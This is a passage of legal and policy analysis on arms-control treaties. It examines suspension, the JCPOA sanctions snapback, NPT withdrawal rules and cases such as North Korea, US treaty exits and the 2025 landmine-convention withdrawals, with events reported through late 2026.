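#### The American countermeasures

The United States responded in stages. It withheld its twice-yearly data from March 2023, after Russia failed to supply any. From 1 June it also stopped telling Russia about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023). It revoked Russian inspectors' visas, denied pending applications and cancelled standard clearances for their aircraft, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. It also withheld telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight.

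These measures fit the legal conditions closely. In most of them, the United States copied steps Russia had already taken, and it could have reversed any of them within days. The United States warned Russia in advance and offered to resume full implementation if Russia complied, according to the US State Department (2023). It also said it would keep to the treaty's central limits. Both governments continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

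The countermeasures did not bring Russia back. In January 2025 the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* still could not certify Russia's compliance, and said that Russia had refused inspections and commission meetings since 2022. Both governments continued to say that they observed the numerical limits. But each had closed the treaty's own channels for checking, so by the end each had to rely on the other's word and on satellites, which can count silos but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

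#### Expiry and what followed

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that an extension would not have served the United States even if it had been legally possible. He cited China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover.

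Before the expiry, Johnson proposed that the United States keep to the limits on its own, even if Russia exceeded them, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. This would not have needed Senate approval. However, it would not have restored inspections, and a government can easily drop a promise it makes only to itself.

Russia and the United States have not agreed on a replacement for the treaty. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible. It ruled out an informal extension after Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits for at least six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries agreed to restore high-level contacts between their armed forces. By late September 2026, negotiations on a successor had not begun,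 and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. They also agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The declaration has no timetable for talks and no commitment to reduce weapons, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

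### The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

Russia's suspension of New START ended after three years because the treaty expired. Its suspension of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which had no expiry date, lasted almost 16 years. Members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in 1990. It capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and set up inspections and yearly data exchanges. A party could withdraw on 150 days' notice by citing extraordinary events, but the treaty had no suspension clause.

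The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an updated version in 1999, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Putin signed a decree suspending the original treaty, and the suspension took effect that December. Russia gave the 150 days' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, although it was not withdrawing. It stopped supplying the required data and accepting inspections, and said that the treaty's limits no longer applied to it.

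The other parties kept meeting their treaty obligations to Russia for almost four more years, hoping it would return. In November 2011 the United States, followed by Britain and other NATO members, stopped giving Russia data and inspections. They presented this as a lawful countermeasure and continued to carry out the treaty among the remaining parties. Because the response applied only to Russia, the other countries still had the inspections and data they had bargained for.

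Russia left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015. It gave notice of withdrawal in 2023, and its obligations ended on 7 November. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary. The American suspension took effect a month later.

This time the United States argued from changed circumstances. It said that Russia's departure and its war against Ukraine, another party, had removed the basis on which the members had agreed to the limits. Nine months earlier, in February, it had rejected Russia's suspension of New START, which rested partly on the same rule. The American case in November was stronger, because a treaty to balance forces in Europe makes little sense without the largest army in Europe, and the United States had not caused the change by breaking the treaty. Still, the United States made the argument easier for others to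 use by relying on it so soon after attacking it.

NATO's patience between 2007 and 2011 was reasonable at first, since sharing the data was a small burden and Russia had not formally left. But Russia received information for years without reciprocating, and the treaty did not require it to decide whether to return. Drafters could fix this by allowing suspension for a limited time, such as one year, after which the party must either resume participation or give notice of withdrawal. The clause could also keep the weapons limits and a minimum of reporting in force during the suspension. However, a hard deadline might lead a government to withdraw when it would otherwise have returned after an election or a change of policy.

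### The Iran deal's automatic penalty

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, wanted a penalty that did not depend on the patience or agreement of the other parties. Iran agreed with Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political arrangement, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* made the rules on UN sanctions binding.

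#### Day by day

Under the JCPOA, the full process from a complaint to the return of UN sanctions takes at least 65 days (Hickey, *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, 2020).

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A participant refers its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit |
| 15 | The commission's time ends. Any participant can take the complaint to the foreign ministers, and the accuser or the accused can request an advisory board alongside the ministers or instead of them |
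| 30 | The ministers' time ends, and the board delivers a non-binding opinion |
| 35 | The commission has spent up to five days on the opinion. If the accuser is still dissatisfied and considers the violation significant, it can stop performing some or all of its commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both |
| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue sanctions relief, the Council's president must do so |
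| 65 | The Council's 30 days end. If it has not adopted the resolution, the old UN sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time |

Each disputing side appoints one member of the three-person advisory board, and the third is independent. The commission and the ministers can extend their 15 days only by consensus, so the accused cannot prolong the talks unless the accuser agrees. If the parties settle the matter during the last 30 days, the accuser can tell the Council and the relief continues.

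#### Why reversing the vote removes the veto

If Britain proposed new sanctions on Iran in the ordinary way, Russia could block them with its veto alone.

Resolution 2231 instead requires a vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief. A Russian veto would defeat that proposal and help bring the sanctions back. To save the relief, Russia would need the usual nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. Each permanent member therefore gave up its usual power to protect Iran with a veto before it knew what the dispute would be about.

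The penalty was severe because it restored all six earlier sanctions resolutions. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. The penalty was therefore a poor response to small violations, because using it would probably end the deal. The accuser could instead suspend some of its own commitments, but that was a weaker threat for governments that mainly wanted UN sanctions.

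#### A false start in 2020

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it tried to trigger the return of UN sanctions, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that it had a lasting right to do so because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. The remaining participants and the Council's president disagreed. The Secretary-General cited uncertainty about whether the sanctions had returned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The text was open to the American reading, but few governments would accept that a party could abandon its commitments and still have the power to punish others for violations. A sentence saying that a party loses the right to trigger sanctions when it leaves would have prevented the dispute.

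Britain, France and Germany (the E3) started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran exceeded the deal's limits. Iran said that it had already used the procedure over the American withdrawal, and the E3 replied that Iran had never used the formal channels. Iran Watch judged in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* that the text seemed to favour the E3. The participants extended the commission's talks on 23 January and then extended them indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The E3 thus agreed to drop the deadline, which was designed to prevent delay.

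Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. Inspectors later verified that it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and had accumulated nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile.

#### August and September 2025

The E3 also faced a deadline, because their power to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The process took 30 days, so they had to notify the Council by about mid-September. An expiry date like this puts pressure on states to use a power before they lose it, even if talks might benefit from more time.

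They gave notice on 28 August. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief, which South Korea had submitted as Council president. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it, while nine members voted against and two abstained, as Mishra reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). The draft would have failed even without the veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later. The 30 days ended on 27 September, and the sanctions returned on paper the next day.

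#### The objections

The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises the governments' letters disputing whether this was valid. Russia wrote that the Joint Commission had never decided to start the dispute procedure and that the participants had reached no consensus on it. Iran wrote that the E3's 2020 attempt was "neither recognized by all participants nor fully exhausted". Both added that the E3 had broken their own commitments and so could not use the penalty. China argued mainly that using it would damage diplomacy. The E3 answered that they had activated the procedure in January 2020, as the deal's coordinator had confirmed at the time, and had met the resolution's conditions.

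Russia's point about consensus is weak, because the deal let any single participant refer a complaint. If starting the procedure had required consensus, Iran could have blocked every case against itself. Iran's point about exhaustion is stronger, because the deal required an accuser to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the 2020 talks had no clear end. However, the binding resolution only encouraged participants to use the deal's procedure, and it required a vote whenever a participant notified the Council of what it *believed* was significant non-performance.

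The E3's own conduct is the most awkward issue for them. In October 2023 they cited Iran's violations and kept sanctions that the deal had scheduled them to lift. Iran had by then been far over its limits for more than two years, which supports treating the E3's decision as a response to a breach. But they had not taken this step through the dispute procedure. On balance the E3 had the stronger legal case, but finishing the procedure they began in 2020 would have strengthened it.

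#### The position in late 2026

More than a year later, the governments still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. Britain says that they bind every UN member. Iran, Russia and China say that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, which took the matter off the Council's agenda. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). Iran's Foreign Ministry has also argued in a document that UN officials had no authority to announce the sanctions' return.

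The dispute has stopped the UN from supervising the sanctions. The committee responsible for them did not meet in the year after they returned, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It has no chair because Council members have not agreed on who should lead the Council's committees. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that would investigate evasion. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

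Direct talks between the United States and Iran have not settled the matter either. A memorandum in June 2026 paused their fighting and allowed 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement, but it lapsed on 17 August without one. In November Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA's board that inspections could fully resume only after attacks on Iran stopped and Iran received credible assurances against new ones, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Iran has a serious safety concern, and the three governments noted that it had authorised all scheduled inspections at its Bushehr power plant that year. But if Iran alone judges whether the assurances are credible, it can keep inspectors away from the bombed sites indefinitely while remaining a party to its safeguards agreement.

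The reversed vote removed the veto over whether the sanctions returned, but the Council still needed ordinary votes to supervise them. Negotiators who copy the reversed vote should give the supervising committee and its experts a mandate that starts automatically with the penalty, and a way to fill vacancies if the members cannot agree. No voting rule could stop Russia and China from refusing to enforce sanctions on their own territory.

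## Giving notice of withdrawal

A state can leave most arms-control agreements without proving that anyone has cheated. In the missile example, B hid 30 extra missiles when a third state threatened it, because the agreement had no supreme-interests clause that would have let B withdraw lawfully.

### The supreme-interests clause, phrase by phrase

The modern withdrawal clause dates from 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) explains where the wording came from. Bunn helped negotiate the later NPT for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

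The Americans and the British brought a draft from August 1962 to the Moscow talks. It listed specific grounds for withdrawal, such as a violation by another party or a dangerous test by a state outside the treaty, most obviously China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. American negotiators also thought they needed a withdrawal clause to win the Senate's consent. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted nothing in the text that hinted at China, and argued that any state could leave a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests. The negotiators compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events". They dropped a proposal to let a departing state call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

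Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw "if it decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. The danger must come from "extraordinary events", and those events must be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. The departing party must give every other party and the UN Security Council three months' notice. The notice must include a statement of those events.

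The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the withdrawing state. Without them, a state would have to show that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and its rivals could dispute that.

The treaty does not define "extraordinary events". In 1995 President Clinton said he would be prepared to use the same clause in the planned Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty if his officials could no longer certify a critical type of American warhead as safe and reliable, according to an American analysis of that treaty. A fault in the country's own arsenal would then count as an extraordinary event. Others have argued that the event must at least be new. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, quotes Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, who argued that neither the unfinished Korean War nor the American nuclear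 arsenal could justify North Korea's withdrawal, because both already existed when it joined in 1985.

The phrase "related to the subject matter" rules out withdrawal over unrelated grievances. B could leave its missile agreement because a third state had put missiles on B's border, but not because A had banned imports of B's fish.

The 1963 treaty did not require a withdrawing state to give reasons or notify the Security Council. The two superpowers added both requirements to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in withdrawals from treaties. The American delegate answered that the Council should discuss a withdrawal because it could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the Council should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself.

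### Who may judge the reasons

Joyner argues that the departing state alone judges whether it has met the test. The article refers to what the state "decides" and to events it "regards" as a threat, and Joyner finds nothing in the negotiating history that contradicts this plain meaning. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a long history of the treaty, reached the same conclusion. The United States conceded in a 2007 working paper that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal, even if the reasons are frivolous.

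Joyner accepts one limit, the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which requires the state to be sincere and not use a pretext. The jurist Egon Schwelb put more weight on this limit. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes his view that the parties could not have intended an "unfettered right" to escape their obligations, even though each interprets the clause for itself.

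Suppose B blames a neighbour's new missiles for its withdrawal, but leaked papers show that B decided to leave two years before the neighbour built them. B would have broken the duty of good faith. Joyner thinks the other parties could criticise B but not overrule it.

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the required statement of reasons lets the other parties and the Security Council judge whether those reasons are adequate. If the Council found that a withdrawal threatened the peace, it could delay or prevent the withdrawal.

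Joyner has the better reading of the clause, because the negotiators considered a list of objective grounds for withdrawal in 1963 and rejected it. But the Security Council's power comes from the UN Charter, not from Article X, and does not depend on whether the state's reasons are good. The Council could accept that a withdrawal was valid and still order the state not to build nuclear weapons, provided that nine members voted for the order and no permanent member vetoed it.

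### How the notice rules differ

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause is the usual model, but negotiators have changed the notice period, the recipients and the required reasons.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who must receive notice | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Extraordinary events that jeopardized supreme interests |
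| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | The other party | Extraordinary events that jeopardized supreme interests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | 90 days | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Extraordinary events that jeopardized supreme interests |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article IX (not in force) | 6 months | All other parties, the Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Extraordinary events that jeopardized supreme interests |
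| Open Skies Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | A depositary and all other parties | None |
| Ottawa landmine convention, Article 20 | 6 months, or until the end of any armed conflict the state is then engaged in | All other parties, the depositary and the Security Council | A full explanation, but no particular grounds |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Article 17 | 12 months, or until the state is no longer party to any armed conflict | The depositary | Extraordinary events that jeopardized supreme interests |

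A depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's formal documents. The Open Skies Treaty does not require a withdrawing party to give reasons, but its depositaries must call a conference of the parties 30 to 60 days after a notice to consider the effects of the withdrawal.

The notice periods have little to do with how dangerous the weapons are. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires half as much notice as the landmine convention, while the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, required two years. The shortest periods apply to nuclear and chemical weapons, which a state might prepare in secret before giving notice.

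### North Korea

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors found evidence suggesting that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to visit other places nearby, but North Korea refused.

On 12 March 1993, after the IAEA's board had backed the inspectors, North Korea gave three months' notice. It cited "Team Spirit", a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the inspectors' lack of impartiality.

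Bunn and Timerbaev argue that neither reason met the test. The exercise was one of many, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that the complaint about the inspectors was unrelated to the treaty's subject. This is doubtful, since the treaty requires inspections and a biased inspectorate would be a serious matter for any party. But unless North Korea had something to hide at the two additional sites, it is much harder to see how a request to visit them jeopardized its supreme interests.

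In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors. China abstained, and would not agree to any measure that compelled North Korea to stay. North Korea meanwhile opened talks with the United States. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

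The inspectors still did not get the access they wanted. The crisis worsened in 1994, and the Clinton administration considered using force. Former President Jimmy Carter then met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel and new reactors.

#### The last day of the notice

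The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. It claimed that 89 days of the 1993 notice period had already run and that only one day remained.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect but has no rule on pausing one. In 1993, North Korea said only that it was suspending its withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev treat this as a revocation, which would mean that North Korea had to give notice again. Ahlström describes the following ten years as a "moratorium".

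North Korea's argument is weak under either description. A notice period gives the other parties time to negotiate and prepare, but they can't stay prepared for a decade in case a state resumes its withdrawal with one day left. If such a pause were valid, every party could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and keep the right to leave with one day's notice.

But North Korea's mistake may only have delayed its exit by three months. Joyner agrees with the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who treats the 2003 announcement as effective on 10 April that year. Asada compares the notice rules to the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. A state that fails to report has broken a rule, but it has still acted in self-defence. Similarly, a state that sends an incomplete notice would owe some form of reparation but would still have left.

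#### An unsettled status

Other parties do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, but they have never formally decided the question. At meetings after 2003, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate, so the parties did not have to either display it or remove it.

The other parties have good reasons not to decide whether North Korea has left the treaty. Declaring that it had left would confirm that a state can violate the treaty, collect the benefits and go, while declaring that it was still a member would leave them with a party that has dozens of nuclear weapons and that they cannot make comply. But if they leave the matter open, the next state to consider withdrawal cannot tell what they would do.

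The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April, a day before the full three-month notice period would have ended, but took no action. China and Russia wanted negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order.

The Council acted only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three and a half years later. Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. It also ordered North Korea to meet the obligations that apply to parties to the treaty. The Council therefore did not have to decide whether North Korea was still a party. North Korea ignored the order and tested again in 2009.

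### Two American withdrawals

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under its terms, giving Russia notice on 13 December 2001. The treaty ended six months later, on 13 June 2002. The United States did not accuse Russia of a violation. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states.

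Joyner objects that this explanation described a changed world and cited no specific extraordinary event. The formal notice came closer to the treaty's wording, because it stated that several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction. Even so, missiles had been spreading for years. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the American right to make it.

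Ahlström found neither the American nor the North Korean reasons for withdrawing persuasive. Ahlström also noted that neither state had suffered for leaving, and worried that this would make later withdrawals easier. The UN did sanction North Korea in 2006, but for a nuclear test rather than for poorly explaining its withdrawal.

The American withdrawal did set back arms control. On 14 June 2002 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, which had never entered into force. The American and Russian presidents had signed a much looser treaty in May, and Bunn and Timerbaev suggest that this treaty was probably one of the concessions the United States made in order to withdraw. The United States used the notice period to prepare, and on 15 June it broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

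#### Open Skies and the notice to Congress

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. The United States announced its withdrawal on 21 May 2020, gave formal notice the next day and left on 22 November.

The treaty did not require reasons, but the United States gave fairly specific ones. It complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and had refused a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. Several European allies shared these concerns but wanted to stay in the treaty, because they had few satellites of their own and relied on the flights. The parties held the required conference in July, but it did not change the American decision.

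In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from Open Skies, a step the treaty itself did not require. President Trump objected to the requirement when he signed the law, and the administration gave its notice without waiting. Democratic committee chairs called this illegal. In September 2020 the Justice Department published an opinion that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's power over treaties, but no court decided the question.

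The 120-day wait could have left the final decision to the next president. If the administration had told Congress on 21 May, it could not have given notice before 18 September, and the withdrawal could not have taken effect until March 2021. Joe Biden became president that January and could have revoked the notice. But the United States might still have left, since the Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, citing Russia's violations.

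Thirty-two members of the House sued to stop the earlier withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, partly because they lacked standing. Domestic law can restrain a government, as it did when the South African court blocked a withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, but only if someone can bring a case before the notice period ends.

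When one country leaves a treaty with many members, the others must decide whether to stay. After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia asked the remaining parties to promise not to share their photographs with it. Russia was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021. The treaty continues without either country, although its main purpose was to reveal their forces.

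### The Ottawa Convention in 2025

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which can kill civilians decades after a war. Russia never joined. In 2025 five of its neighbours decided that they might need mines to slow a Russian invasion:

- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December.
- Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026.
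- Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

The states withdrawing from the mine-ban convention had to explain their reasons but did not have to claim extraordinary events. All of them cited the threat from Russia, which was a credible explanation. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the convention, so it would have to make or buy new ones before it could lay any.

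#### The rule for states at war

If a state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period expires, Article 20 keeps it bound until the conflict ends. The rule exists because the ban matters most during a war, when a government is most tempted to lay mines.

The rule also gives a threatened state a reason to leave early. If Finland had waited until Russia attacked, it could not have left until the war was over. The five governments withdrew while they were still at peace. Drafters who use such a rule to keep members during a crisis should expect some to leave at the first sign of one.

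Ukraine, which joined the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines in 2005, was already at war when President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, so a withdrawal could not take effect before the fighting ended. In July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. It relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, one of the grounds that Russia had used to suspend New START.

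Several parties objected to Ukraine's suspension, and they have the stronger legal case. The convention bans the use of mines "under any circumstances", and its exit rule expressly provides for war, so it is very difficult to argue that the parties did not foresee one. If a state could suspend the convention whenever war broke out, the rule against leaving during a war would have no effect. Ukraine's military argument is much better than its legal one, since Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines on Ukrainian land and no treaty stops it.

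### Proposals to make exit harder

North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty led several governments to propose new rules on withdrawal to the treaty's 2005 review conference. Most wanted to attach consequences to withdrawal without amending Article X, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers.

#### Inspection during the notice period

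A state that gives notice must still comply fully for three months, but North Korea offered no inspections during its notice period in 1993. In 2004, a panel of former leaders and senior officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed that a notice should trigger an immediate check of the state's compliance with the treaty, ordered by the Security Council if necessary.

A state's main safeguards agreement with the IAEA normally lasts only as long as the state is a party to the treaty, so the three-month notice period may be the agency's last chance to inspect. A determined violator could still refuse inspections, but the refusal would give the Council useful information before the withdrawal took effect.

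#### Equipment obtained under the treaty

States that forgo nuclear weapons can receive civilian nuclear technology, some of which could help them make a bomb after they leave the treaty. Before the 2005 conference, the European Union agreed that nuclear materials and facilities developed for peaceful purposes should stay under inspection after a withdrawal, and that anything supplied by another country should be frozen, then dismantled or returned. Japan wanted suppliers' contracts to include a right to take the items back.

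Requiring a withdrawing state to return the nuclear equipment it was supplied is arguably fair, since the state obtained it by promising to use it peacefully. But it is hard to collect a reactor from a country that refuses to hand it over. The rule would also have covered only part of North Korea's programme. Moscow had supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, but North Korea later learned to mine its own uranium and to build its own reactors and plutonium plant. The rule would be more useful against a state that still depends on foreign fuel and spare parts.

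#### Liability and an automatic Council meeting

Japan, the United States and the UN panel also wanted to make clear that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it withdrew. This is already the general rule under the Vienna Convention, so the proposal would mainly keep states from using withdrawal as an excuse.

The United States wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal, and the European Union wanted governments to affirm that a withdrawal could threaten international peace. Bunn and Timerbaev read the European position as support for force if the Council authorised it. That reading somewhat overstates the position, because the Council can also respond to such a threat with sanctions or other measures.

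Russia was willing to consider political measures but not a revision of the treaty. Many non-aligned states opposed new conditions on withdrawal because they saw it as a sovereign right and thought the nuclear powers had neglected their own duty to disarm. The 2005 conference reached no substantive agreement.

In 2009 the Security Council adopted part of the programme in Resolution 1887. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", confirmed that states remain liable for violations committed before withdrawal, and encouraged suppliers to demand a right of return. The promise is the nearest thing to an automatic meeting, but it does not specify what the Council should do when it meets, and a single permanent member can still block any measure.

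Continued inspection and an early Council meeting seem the most worthwhile of these proposals. They add little to what a law-abiding state already owes, and they still allow a state with a genuine security problem to withdraw. A rule that let the Council veto every withdrawal would be harder to defend, because the five nuclear powers would decide whether a threatened state could abandon its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

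### The 2026 review conference

*Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper from eleven states in the Vienna Group of Ten, covered ways to discourage withdrawal from the treaty. The United Nations listed measures on withdrawal among the subjects for the review conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026.

The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, and therefore adopted none of the proposals to restrict withdrawal. Its president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to the parties because he could see that they did not agree. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this sentence and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

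The parties could not agree on a message to North Korea, the one state that had announced its withdrawal. The drafters dropped a paragraph on its nuclear programme in the last round, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea's delegate regretted that the document could not carry "even a simple message", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

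The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them separately. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it and it failed. The next review conference is in 2031.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its politicians have often talked about leaving. On 20 September 2026, eleven days after the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill. On 4 October, a member of the parliament's board said lawmakers would examine the issue, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran would meet its obligations as long as it remained a member. Lawmakers have registered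 ten proposals to leave, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*.

None of these bills is a notice under Article X. Iran said in November that it had not suspended its commitments (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026). Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the parliament's national security committee, said later that month that lawmakers could pass a bill urgently but that the state's leadership had to make the decision (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The bills let Iran threaten to leave while it keeps the diplomatic benefits of membership.

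Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, has also said that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of the bombed facilities unless it condemns the attacks on them. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a strongly hostile editorial, correctly replied on 2 December that no clause in the treaty makes inspections conditional on a political statement.

If Iran gave notice, it could offer better reasons than North Korea or the United States had. Joyner thought in 2012, before the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants, that its complaints were at least as compelling as the American case for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Military attacks on inspected nuclear sites are extraordinary events, and they plainly relate to the subject matter of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other parties would answer that for years before the strikes, Iran had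 failed to explain undeclared uranium.

The three-month notice period would continue to run during that dispute. If Iran gave notice on 1 January 2027, its treaty obligations would end on 1 April, and its safeguards agreement would end with them. The IAEA would then lose its legal right to look for roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it has been unable to verify since June 2025.

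## Whether these procedures deter cheating and hurried exit

A government that finds a weapons limit too strict can comply anyway, leave openly or cheat. Procedures for notice, referral and withdrawal are meant to make cheating riskier and hasty exit less tempting. Whether they work depends partly on why governments break agreements, which scholars have disagreed about since the early 1990s.

### Why governments break agreements

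Many violations are not deliberate cheating, as Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993). A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to do what it promised, or its economy may change in ways it cannot control. They recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They expect little from sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

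Chayes and Chayes expect governments to keep most promises, partly because officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty. They follow the rules until something makes them reconsider. A government also doesn't have to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and many of its agencies will have argued over the terms before it signs. In the United States, arms-control positions involve the State and Defense departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, among others. Once a treaty is in force, an official who wants to violate it outright has to persuade many colleagues.

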